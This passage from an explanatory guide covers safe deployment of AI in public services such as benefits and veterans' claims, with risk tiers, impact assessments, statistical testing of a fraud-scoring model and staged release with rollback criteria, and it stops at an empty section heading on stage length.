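# Deploying AI safely in public services: staged release, incident response, fallback and regulation

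## What can go wrong when a public service uses AI

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from the public, sort applications, flag suspected fraud and support decisions about benefits, health and policing. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members, the official count of AI uses rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) presented these figures to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. The auditor had asked VA in 2023 to correct its inventory of AI uses, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

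An agency that wants to release such a system safely follows a written deployment protocol. The protocol lists, in order, the steps for releasing, monitoring, pausing and withdrawing the system, sets limits, and names who is responsible.

1. Set the risk tier. The agency assigns the use to a class according to the harm it could do, and the class fixes how strict the controls are.
2. Test. Before testing starts, the agency fixes an acceptance threshold, the measured level of performance that the system must reach. It can also try shadow running, in which the AI processes real cases but its output affects nobody.
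3. Release in stages. A pilot, limited in scale and time, shows whether the system should go further. A canary release then sends a small share of live cases to the new version and raises the share only if it performs well. Between stages comes a gate, where a named person lets the release proceed, pauses it or ends it.
4. Review. Staff check the output and can overrule it.
5. Monitor. Staff look for drift, a change in performance over time because cases, data or the model have changed.
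6. Respond. An incident is an event in which the system causes harm or comes close to it. Staff may answer with a rollback to the previous version or a kill switch, a tested means of turning the AI off at once.
7. Fall back. The agency delivers the service another way while the AI is off, wrong or unavailable.
8. Repair. The agency reverses wrong decisions and makes good the losses they caused, which together make up redress.

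The UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has published a reference model with much the same sequence. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) treats a system that does not meet all seven minimum commitments as an experiment, which must stay inside a controlled environment.

The organisation that supplies an AI system is its provider, and the one that uses it, here usually a public agency, is its deployer. A regulator sets or enforces the rules that both must follow, and inspectors, auditors and ombudsmen investigate what went wrong. One body can be both provider and deployer. For example, VA staff wrote the rules for automating survivors' death-benefit claims, and VA's technology office turned them into code. An agency that buys its system sends out decision letters under its own name, but it may not be able to see how the system works or control when the provider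 changes it.

### What sets a public service apart

Benefits claimants have only one office to apply to, so they can't go elsewhere if they dislike its chatbot, as a shop's customers can. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took its online services down after a cyber-attack in November 2026, 8.4 million claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, lost access to their online journals, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

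Public decisions also carry legal force. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or job searches. A person who lost the payment for repeated failures had to go four weeks without it and then reapply, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The law often governs the form of a decision as well as its result, so a system can reach the right result and still produce an unlawful decision. A VA notice, for instance, must summarise the evidence and identify any findings in the claimant's favour, because those findings bind later decision-makers.

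Automation can repeat an error across a whole caseload, because a gap in a letter template affects every letter that uses it, while a careless caseworker affects only their own cases. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a system for survivors' claims that reads scanned documents, applies fixed rules and can grant a benefit with no human involvement. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), an audit by the VA's Office of Inspector General, covered an estimated 8,100 such decisions from one year. At least 8,000 of them had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. Most of these claimants did qualify on the evidence, so the financial damage was much smaller than that figure suggests. Improper payments affected at least 2% of decisions, about 160, and came to at least $2.7 million.

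The people affected often find it hard to object. The Ombudsman put the usual Australian job seeker's payment at roughly A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, against a poverty line of A$978 for a single adult, and noted that recipients include homeless people and survivors of domestic abuse. Even a confident claimant can struggle. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a former bank manager in Michigan who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, but was denied it because of an error in the state's benefits system. She pushed back for months before the state reversed the denial, and several times wanted to stop. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often a system fails. The harm can also last after the error is corrected. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists ruined credit, lost independence, worsened health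 and preventable death among the harms from algorithms in public benefits.

### Five causes of failure

Sorting failures by cause is useful because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Much of the best evidence is about older, fixed-rule software, which auditors have had longer to examine. Models that learn from data pose an added difficulty because, as Thomas warned, even their designers may not fully understand how they produce an output.

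The most obvious cause of failure is wrong output. A 2023 inspection, quoted by The War Horse, found that VA's Automated Decision Support, which assists claims staff but does not make the final decision, "identified false evidence, and missed relevant information".

Software can also follow its specification and still break the law. Australian law used to require officials to cancel a job seeker's payment for persistent failures. In April 2022 a new law let officials choose whether to cancel, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically, and by July 2024 it had unlawfully cut off 964 people. Testing its accuracy against the specification would not have caught this, because the software did what the specification required. CDDO's matrix of nine failure modes has no row for this problem, although its risk categories include legal compliance.

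Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee safe use, because staff can wrongly accept an AI system's output or wrongly override it. Senior officers at West Midlands Police repeated false claims from Microsoft's Copilot assistant when they argued for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force had skipped "even basic due diligence". Staff at VA improperly overrode its claims software a dozen times, which led to more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*.

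A fourth cause is a change to the model. A provider's update can alter a system's behaviour after the agency has tested it, which makes the test results out of date. The clearest public example is a change for the better. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after a test with nearly 200 people pointed to racial bias, and the force now believes that an update to the algorithm has corrected the problem, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Updates can also introduce bias, and only a new test will show whether an update has added or removed it.

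Lastly, the system may be unavailable. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) describes how users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reported failures on the evening of 3 September 2026. An agency that kept one of these as a backup for another could have lost both. The rest of the service can fail too. The DWP attack stopped people from submitting new claims or updates online, according to *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

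The causes of failure often overlap. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 US court dockets on disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits. She traced unlawful results to flawed data, poor design choices and the limits of the systems, all arising when officials turn a statute into code. Court records over-represent people who had the means or help to sue, so they are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they fail.

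### Chatbots, scoring models and agents

The possible harm also depends on what the system does. A chatbot can cause harm when a person acts on a wrong answer. The Open Data Institute compared chatbots' answers about UK public services with official sources. Many were correct, but the chatbots rarely responded that they did not know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Newer models have since surpassed those tested, so the error rates will go out of date sooner than the warning about overconfident answers. Such errors are hard to find because someone wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, which leaves the agency with no decision on file and her with nothing to appeal. New York's MyCity chatbot became known for wrong answers of this kind about the law.

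A sorting or scoring model ranks cases or picks some out for attention. DWP uses one to help detect possible fraud in Universal Credit (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*), and Amsterdam tested another, Smart Check, on welfare applications. People may never learn that they were scored. They can face delay, intrusive questions or a false accusation, and some groups can be harmed more than others. When the agency treats a flag as proof, the result can be ruinous, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system.

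An agent takes steps on a person's behalf, such as submitting a claim, changing bank details or withdrawing an appeal, so its mistakes take effect before anyone has read them. VA's automated system for survivors is not an agent in this sense, but it shows how quickly an error can get through when no person checks the output before payment. In one case it approved $22,692 within two days, and inspectors later found the approval wrong, Task & Purpose reported. When an agent works for a claimant, its mistakes can also make the claimant appear to have lied, because benefit forms usually carry a declaration that the contents are true.

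### An illustrative benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a week, or 2,000 on each of five working days. Of these, 3% need investigation because something in them is false or missing. That is 300 a week, or 60 a day. The other 9,700 do not need investigation. The office cannot investigate everyone, so it buys a scoring model that flags cases for checking, and staff make the decisions.

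The model can raise a false alarm about an application that needs no investigation, or miss one that does. Far more applications are sound than need investigation, so each percentage point on the false-alarm rate represents 97 people a week, while each point on the miss rate represents 3 cases. A false-alarm rate of 5% would send 485 sound applications to the investigators every week, more than the 300 that the office is looking for.

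The imbalance between false alarms and real cases grows as the target gets rarer. VA uses a model to spot thieves who redirect veterans' payments to their own accounts, and it estimates that only one or two in every 1,000 changes of bank details are fraudulent. At the same illustrative false-alarm rate of 5%, 10,000 changes would produce about 500 false alarms, compared with 10 to 20 real frauds.

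### Harm from a model that works as designed

O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the threat to marginalised communities is less that algorithmic systems will fail than that they "will work exactly as designed". O'Sullivan is referring to designs that build existing inequities into software. But even a well-designed model changes how applicants and staff behave, and its accuracy figures do not measure those changes.

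Eligible people may stop applying when they hear what happened to neighbours whose applications were flagged. A flag can mean more documents, a longer wait and a sense of being under suspicion. Applicants have reason to worry, and Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, links wrongful fraud accusations by algorithm to bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma. The number of eligible people who stay away for this reason is hard to establish, because an agency keeps no file on someone who never applied. If one in a hundred of the illustrative office's applicants gave up, it would receive 100 fewer applications a week. The model's error rates might not change, and spending would fall, so a manager could easily mistake the result for success.

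AI can also move work to another stage instead of removing it. VA's drive to shrink its backlog of claims led to denials, inaccurate decisions and prolonged appeals, according to Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*. That was a general push for speed, but AI is usually promoted as a way to work faster too. Suppose a tool saves the illustrative office six minutes on each application, or 1,000 hours a week. If faster and terser decisions also bring 200 extra appeals a week at five hours each, the appeals will take up all the time saved. Calls from people asking what a letter or a chatbot meant can also use up the saving. An agency that measures only the automated stage will miss this extra work.

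Staff may also gradually lose the skill to decide unaided. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years observing a child welfare agency where caseworkers dealt daily with algorithms at critical points in the process. Staff get less practice at judgements that the software makes every day. At VA, survivors' claims that meet the rules go through automatically and staff get the rest, so a new employee there may have few simple cases to learn on. This loss of skill is more a plausible risk than a measured one. It would matter most when the AI is off and the fallback depends on people who can still do the work.

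### The process that AI replaces

Staff who decide without AI also make mistakes, so it is fairer to compare AI with the existing process than with perfection. VA made errors in 17,900 disability cases in the year to May 2025, according to *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026). In a separate audit of decisions that cut or ended benefits, VA OIG (2026) found that staff had closed claims prematurely in both periods it examined. Roughly a third of the sampled reductions contained due-process errors, which cost veterans at least $16.9 million, according to *The VA's Paperwork Problem* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

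Comparing that third with the 2% of automated death-benefit decisions that led to improper payments does not show that automation did better than staff, because the first figure counts procedural errors in reductions and the second counts wrong payments in grants. By the procedural measure, almost all the automated decisions failed. VA's own quality reviews could not have shown which did better either, because VA had been checking automated claims against a less rigorous list than the one it used for staff.

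The errors also differ in who loses money. VA's automation can only grant claims and sends the rest to a person. Its payment errors therefore tend to cost taxpayers, while staff errors in reducing benefits cost veterans. An agency can choose to limit automation to granting claims before it knows how accurate its model will be.

A sound comparison puts the same applications through both processes and applies the same checklist to the results. CDDO asks for similar evidence at the pilot stage, showing how the AI compares with a manual or rules-based alternative. The office also needs to know whose applications went wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the illustrative office's staff and its model would each mishandle 2% of applications, or 200 a week. The staff's errors are spread across many kinds of case, and a colleague may catch some of them. The model's errors could affect the same people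 week after week, such as those with irregular earnings.

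## Setting the risk tier and the conditions for release

The illustrative benefits office has to choose a risk tier for its scoring model before testing it, because the tier determines how much evidence the office must collect and who must approve the release. The tier depends on the use more than on the technology. The same language model can be low-risk when staff use it to search their own manuals and high-risk when the office uses it to tell claimants what they are owed.

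### Four ways to classify a use

US federal agencies classify uses of AI as high-impact or not. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to government services. It lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers benefits, including deciding applications, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, for instance by arguing that staff base their decisions mainly on something else, so agencies can exempt their own systems from the rules. Software that only follows human-written rules does not count as AI, so the US rules would probably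 not have covered the Australian system that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a tool that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a caseworker then investigates, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. They place a tool that only decides which caseworker receives an application outside the list. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, but its entry on public benefits has no such exemption.

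A supplier can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as translating applications or summarising medical reports that a caseworker must check. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the draft guidelines as keeping this exemption narrow. The exemption never covers profiling (automatically evaluating people from their personal data), so the benefits office's model could not qualify. The US rules are stricter about translation, which is presumed to be high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision.

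The EU duties for Annex III uses apply only from 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards. Only one of these had appeared by October 2026. The list of Annex III uses looks more settled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission reviewed it in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes.

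Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment to score a project and assign it an impact level from I to IV. The level depends largely on how long a decision's effects last and how easily the government can reverse them, ranging from brief and reversible at Level I to perpetual and irreversible at Level IV. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Strong safeguards can reduce a project's score by 15% and so lower its level, whereas in the EU a use listed as high-risk stays in that class even with a safeguard such as human review.

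The reference model from the UK's CDDO has four risk tiers. R1 (low) covers uses such as searching internal documents, R2 (medium) covers staff productivity and non-critical advice, and R3 (high) covers eligibility, triage and sensitive advice. R4 (critical) covers decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups and statutory functions. An R1 system needs basic testing and usage logs, while an R4 system needs an external audit and quarterly recertification. Teams can release common R1 and R2 uses without a special board review, but R3 and R4 uses need approval from the department's assurance board.

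The benefits office's model would fall in the strict class in the EU, and in the US unless the agency rebutted the presumption. Its UK tier is less clear, because benefits triage is a listed example of R3, but many applicants are vulnerable and paying benefits is a statutory function, which points to R4. When two tiers fit, the office should choose the higher one, because relaxing the controls later is easier than undoing harm.

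### Does the UK model bind departments?

The UK model appears to be a proposal that binds nobody, although it is worded as if it were compulsory. The web page that lists it, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, carries a notice that the page is an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page", for use only in developing content for future publication. Yet under the model every AI-enabled public service "must satisfy" seven commitments, and departments need a central board's approval to go below its performance floors. Parts of the model look unfinished. The overview labels the tiers from "Minimal" to "Eager", terms from a separate scale for how much risk an organisation will accept, while the detailed table labels them from "Low" to "Critical".

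The official guidance leaves much more to each department. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on GOV.UK in September, describes itself as a starting point. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact, multiplies the two scores, and compares the result with the amount of risk its department has decided to accept. The toolkit leaves the team to decide what level of performance a system must maintain.

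Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1), though a benefits office should treat them very differently. Fixed tiers avoid this because a use that could do grave harm stays in a high tier however unlikely the harm seems. Departments can also choose to follow the CDDO model. Its nine risk categories come from the toolkit, so a team that uses both would not have to sort its risks twice.

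### What an impact assessment contains

A US agency must complete a written impact assessment before it deploys high-impact AI. Vought requires the assessment to include seven items, which would apply to the benefits office's model as follows.

1. Purpose and expected benefit, compared with the present process. The office wants to find more of the 300 applications a week that need investigation, so it has to measure how many its staff find now. Without that figure, nobody can tell later whether the model helped.
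2. Data. The office summarises the data behind the model's design, training, testing and operation, explains why they suit the purpose, and describes any information they contain about legally protected groups. Old investigation files are a risky source, because staff found problems only where they looked.
3. Effects on people. The assessment covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and considers the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. The office should name the groups that could fare worse, such as people with irregular earnings or limited English, and explain how it will protect them.
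4. Reassessment. The office sets dates for repeating the assessment, and decides which tests it will rerun after a significant change to the system.
5. Costs. These include direct costs and expected savings. An honest estimate counts the hours that investigators will spend on false alarms.
6. Independent review. A reviewer who took no part in the development looks for gaps, and the comments go to the person who will accept the risk. The reviewer works for the same agency, so this is a weaker check than the external audit that the UK model attaches to R4.
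7. A signature accepting the risk. Vought encourages agencies to give this job to an official who is accountable for the results of the programme. That official then answers for the harm as well as the savings.

UK departments address many of the same issues in two documents, a data protection impact assessment and an equality impact assessment. CDDO expects both before the service has any real users.

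A team can fill in every heading of an assessment with assertions alone. Under CDDO's scoring guide for assurance answers, "We have tested this" earns one point out of four. An answer earns all four if it reports what the tests found, describes the control, names its owner and explains what would make the team revise it. The independent reviewer could score each of the seven items on the same scale.

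### Testing a model the agency cannot inspect

The illustrative office bought its model, so it may have no access to the code or the training data. Vought still requires agencies without that access to test by another method, such as sending cases to the AI service and observing the outputs, or giving test data to the supplier and getting the results back.

If the office queries the service itself, it starts with past applications for which experienced staff have established the correct outcome. It removes names and other identifying details that the model does not need, sends the applications through the supplier's ordinary interface and compares the outputs with the correct outcomes. It can also send pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the postcode, to see whether that detail changes the score. The office should record the date and model version with the results.

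Giving the data to the supplier is less reliable, because the supplier then sees the test cases. Vought tells agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their systems on test data, since a system trained this way can look accurate in the test and perform worse in use. The office can reduce this risk by withholding the correct outcomes, scoring the results itself and using new cases for each test.

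Neither method shows why the model produces a given score, and both can miss rare combinations of circumstances that were not in the test cases. The supplier's documents can fill some of these gaps. Vought encourages agencies to document a system's known limitations and the origin of its training data. Agencies will find it easier to get this information from a supplier before signing the contract than afterwards.

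A service can also be faulty even when its model is good. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) recommends both evaluating the model and testing the whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces. A test of the model alone would not find a defective letter template like those behind many of VA's unlawful notices. The UK's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers systems that departments buy as well as those they build. It offers a minimum set of tests, which departments may adapt.

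### The UK floors and what justifies them

CDDO proposes default acceptance thresholds for each tier, which it calls floors:

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs on a test set, at least | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Gap in accuracy between protected groups, at most | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims, at most | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
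| Correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests, at least | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Protected groups are people who share a characteristic covered by equality law, such as age, sex or race. An unsupported claim is a statement in an AI system's answer that its sources do not back up. A service that falls below a floor must pause. If it is in the amber band above the floor, the team must fix problems before the service counts as fully acceptable.

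The choice of tier can decide whether a system passes. GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance, launched in May 2026 after it was found to be 90% accurate in tests, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. That meets the minimum accuracy for R2 but not for R3. R2 covers non-binding guidance and R3 covers advice with real consequences for citizens, and an answer about eligibility for a benefit can be both.

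CDDO does not explain how it chose its numbers. It defends having them on practical grounds, arguing that departments often fail to deploy AI at all because nobody is sure what "good enough" looks like. A round number can end that uncertainty even if a slightly different one would have worked as well, and a team that has to meet a published figure cannot quietly choose an easier one.

But no single number can suit every use in a tier. At R3 a system may get 8% of its outputs wrong, which would be 800 a week at the illustrative office. That might be tolerable if each error put an application in the wrong queue for an hour, but not if it stopped someone's payment. The floors also don't depend on how well staff do now. A system that scores 91% would fail even if staff get only 88% of cases right, while one that scores 93% would pass and make the service worse if staff get 98% right. The floors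 are therefore best treated as a minimum, to which an agency adds conditions based on the harm each kind of error causes and how well its staff do now.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the office tests an AI system on 400 past applications and it gets 376 right, or 94%. That is above the R3 floor of 92%, but another 400 applications would have produced a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty as a range around the score. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

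The usual quick formula multiplies the standard error, √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400) or about 1.2 percentage points, by 1.96. This gives a margin of 2.3 points and an interval from 91.7% to 96.3%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for rates close to 100%, gives 91.2% to 95.9%. Both intervals include rates below 92%, so the test has not shown that the system meets the floor. To show this by Wilson's method, the office would need 379 correct results out of 400, or the same 94% on about 710 applications. CDDO requires teams to report a confidence interval for accuracy only at R4, so a team at R3 could pass on the 94% alone.

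Gaps between groups are even harder to measure, because the office has to split its sample. With 100 cases from each of two groups and accuracy of about 92% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, wider than the 5-point gap that R3 allows. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points takes about 900 cases per group. Small groups may take months to produce that many cases, and they are often the groups the office has most reason to worry about. Equal accuracy also does not establish that a model is fair, because there are competing definitions of fairness.

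Serious errors, such as wrongly stopping a payment, may not appear in a test. If their true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 300 cases with no serious error is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 100 serious errors a week at the illustrative office. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the office would need 3,000 cases without a serious error.

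The same arithmetic applies to the R4 limit of 1% for unsupported claims. A team needs about 300 answers with no unsupported claim to show that its system meets the limit, and about 475 if it finds one.

The rule of three works only if the cases are independent and representative. Three hundred applications from one employer's laid-off staff may all test the same few features of the system, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent cases. A sample of simple applications reveals little about errors in complicated ones. Reviewers also have to recognise serious errors, and VA's less rigorous checklist for automated claims shows how an agency can miss them.

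### Why overall accuracy misleads

The office's scoring model needs a different kind of test, because the applications it looks for are rare. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the applications that need investigation. Suppose also that it has a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves alone 90% of those that do not. In an average week of 10,000 applications, the results would be:

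| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs investigation | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Does not need investigation | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

The model correctly flags 240 applicants who need investigation and wrongly flags 970 who don't, so an investigator who takes a flag as a sign of probable guilt will be wrong about four times out of five.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The model handles 240 + 8,730 = 8,970 applications correctly, or 89.7%. A model that never flagged anybody would handle 9,700 correctly, or 97%. It would find no fraud and no missing documents, yet it would meet the R4 accuracy floor of 95%, while the useful model would fail even at R3. The model that flagged nobody could also meet the floor for gaps between groups if the share of applications needing investigation differed by no more than three points from one group to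 another.

The model has some value despite its many wrong flags. If staff picked 1,210 applications at random, they would expect to find about 36 that needed investigation, while the model finds 240. Experienced staff probably do better than chance, and the impact assessment should establish by how much. The office also has to weigh the extra cases found against the 970 people a week who would needlessly face questions or delay.

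A random test sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Among 400 applications, only about 12 would need investigation. If the model flagged 10 of those 12, the interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. The office should therefore add applications that it already knows needed investigation. With 400 of these, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of about four points. But these are all cases that somebody caught, so the test may overstate how well the model finds problems that staff have always missed.

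The office can base its acceptance threshold on the number of cases its investigators can take. Suppose that is 500 a week. If 240 flags are correct, no more than 260 can be wrong, which is 2.7% of the 9,700 sound applications. The model would need a specificity of about 97.3% instead of 90%. The office could get closer to that by flagging only applications with higher scores, but the model would then find fewer of the 300 that need investigation. The office therefore needs one condition for sensitivity and another for wrong flags, and in both cases the whole confidence interval should be within the limit. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of sound applications in the test, the test would need about 2,100 sound applications to show that the true rate is below 2.7%. That is little more than a day's intake, although confirming that each application was sound would take staff much longer.

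The office should write down both limits before it sees any results, because managers who have already paid for the model will be tempted to accept a lower figure after a disappointing test.

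## Releasing in stages

Suppose the scoring model in the benefits office example has met both of its limits on past applications. The office still doesn't know how the model will handle next month's applications, or what investigators and applicants will do once a flag has consequences. A staged release lets the office find out while the model's mistakes can affect only a few people. Each stage also delays the model's benefits, so it should be able to reveal something earlier stages could not.

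### What each stage can reveal

An offline test uses past cases, so it is easy to repeat and cannot hurt anyone. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) describes two useful forms. Baseline testing compares the AI with whatever does the job now, including staff working by hand, and back-to-back testing runs two versions of a system on the same historical data. But past cases go out of date when the rules or the applicants change, and they reflect the blind spots of the staff who decided them.

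In shadow running, the model would score all 10,000 applications in a week while investigators worked as usual without seeing the scores. This would show the office whether live data arrive in the expected form, whether the system copes on busy days and whether it flags about as many people as it did in the test. The office would not know whether the flags were right, because investigators would not check most of the applications that only the model flagged. To find out, staff can check a random sample of all applications. The scores play no part in choosing the sample, so the model's output still affects nobody.

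A pilot with volunteers shows whether people understand the output and what they do with it. The Australian agency's *AI transition stages and dimensions* gives the example of a tool that an agency builds and tries on historical case files, then gives to a small group of policy officers in one division. Volunteers tend to be more confident and more forgiving than other users, and a few dozen are unlikely to encounter a rare error. The benefits office would have to recruit investigators as volunteers instead of applicants, because people with something to hide won't volunteer for a fraud check.

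In limited live use, an agency applies the system to real decisions, but only in one office or for one kind of case. It caps the number of cases and has enough staff to check every result. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check on welfare applications was one example. This stage can reveal effects on the rest of the service, such as longer waits or more appeals, but it provides little evidence about the cases left out.

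A canary release might start with 5% of live cases, then move to 25% and then 100%. These cases are the ordinary mix, so the results are a better guide to full service. Rare cases are still hard to assess, because one week at 5% would include only about 15 applications that need investigation and about five from any group that makes up 1% of applicants.

Some effects appear only after full release. Applicants may learn what triggers a flag and change what they write, and fewer eligible people may apply. Earlier stages cannot rule these effects out, so the office has to keep monitoring once the system is fully released.

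### The gates in the UK sequence

CDDO's reference model has four phases: pilot, managed beta, beta and live. Offline tests and shadow running fit roughly into the pilot phase, trials with volunteers into managed beta, and limited live use into beta, with a canary release leading to live. CDDO lists the evidence expected in each phase but leaves each team to decide which results would end the release, so the last column gives examples for the benefits office.

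| Phase and its question | Evidence needed | Result that ends the release |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: is this worth pursuing? | Prototype results, a log of failures, a comparison with a manual or rules-based alternative | The model finds no more of the 300 weekly cases than staff already do |
| Managed beta: is it safe with limited users under controlled conditions? | Results on representative scenarios, privacy and security assessments, fairness tests, a rollback plan | Investigators treat flags as proof of guilt, and training does not change this |
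| Beta: is it safe with real users? | A performance dashboard, a log of a rehearsed rollback, instructions for incidents, a plan for monitoring differences between groups | The model wrongly flags more than 2.7% of sound applications, and the team cannot reduce this without missing too many real cases |
| Live: is it safe at scale, even when the AI fails? | Staff on call, live dashboards, controls on updates, a fallback if the supplier fails | Investigations and appeals cost more than the extra cases are worth |

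CDDO lists "stop" as an option only at the end of the pilot. At the next two gates a team can proceed, fix problems or pause, and at the final gate it can go live, go live in a limited way, delay or reassess. This is a weakness, because stopping gets harder as a department spends more money and makes more promises. The office should write a stopping condition for every gate before the release begins.

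The model is also unclear about who decides. It makes the senior responsible owner, a single named official, accountable for the decision to go live, and lists the department's assurance board as a body to consult. But elsewhere it gives the board the power to approve going live and to make the decisions at the gates. The office could settle this by requiring both the owner and the board to agree to the release.

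A system can also fail between gates. CDDO's triggers for a pause include any of the most severe security incidents, a gap between groups that widens over two rounds of monitoring, and running costs more than one and a half times the business case's estimate.

### Australia's rollout and rollback criteria

Australia's technical standard has some criteria that agencies must satisfy to meet it and others that are recommended. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires a phased rollout as one of the mandatory criteria. An agency can split traffic between the old and new versions or start with a subset of users. Before release, it must also check that the whole system is ready, including the code, model and data.

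The criteria for reversing a release are only recommendations. Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* advises agencies to:

- write a strategy for rollout and rollback that protects data from corruption
- shift traffic gradually, so that demand does not overwhelm the new system
- run health checks before sending it any cases, and keep checking during the release
- return automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure defined in advance, and have a person decide what to do about any other failure.

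Under these two statements alone, an agency could release a system in phases without a working way to roll it back. The standard is also fairly weak in practice. It is only guidance for pilots, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it when it published the standard in July 2025.

Automatic rollback suits failures that software can detect, such as missing scores or a model that suddenly flags half of all applications. Software cannot easily detect that a flag was unfair, so the benefits office would need someone with the authority to roll back the model when a caseworker reports a problem. Any letters already sent also stay in force after a rollback.

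### Choosing who goes first

Random assignment gives the most trustworthy result. If chance alone decides which applicants go through the new system, the two groups should be alike in everything else, and any difference too large to be luck probably comes from the system. The office should assign people instead of applications, so that nobody moves between the two processes. Giving everyone the same chance of an error may still be unfair, because a wrongly delayed payment does far more damage to someone with no savings. The office could exclude the people whom a delay would hurt most and randomise the rest, although the results would then apply only to the people included.

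A release in one region is easier to run, because the office trains only one team and can warn local advice centres. It also puts all the early harm on one community. The comparison with other regions is weak, since a factory closure in the chosen region could change the applications more than the model does. Choosing several districts at random helps, but applicants in the same district share an office and a job market, so 1,000 applicants assigned by district provide less evidence than 1,000 assigned individually.

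It is sensible to start with low-risk cases because early mistakes do less damage there. But the results don't carry over to difficult cases. A model that works for people with one steady job may fail for those with irregular earnings, who also wait longest for any improvement the system brings.

Volunteers have agreed to take part, which matters most when the risks are poorly understood. But they are less likely to include people with limited English or little confidence online, so the agency may design the service around those who need it least. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would also confuse the effect of the system with existing differences between the two groups. To avoid this, the agency can admit half the volunteers at random, put the rest on a waiting list, and compare the two halves.

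### Why the comparison has to run at the same time

Results in a benefits office change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose 2% of decisions usually lead to an appeal, but 3% do in the canary group's first month. Comparing that rate with the previous month's would suggest that the model is causing harm. But if 3% of decisions made the old way that month also led to appeals, the cause is more likely something that affected both groups, such as a rule change. A comparison with the previous month can also miss a real problem with the model if appeals fell across the whole office for other reasons.

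For this kind of question, the Australian standard recommends A/B testing, which compares versions at the same time in real conditions. Staff have to check both groups of applicants equally thoroughly, or the group they check harder will appear to have more errors. Even then, the groups can affect each other. If the model's false alarms take up the investigators' time, applicants in both groups wait longer and the comparison shows no difference, so the office should also track the total waiting time.

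### How long a stage should last

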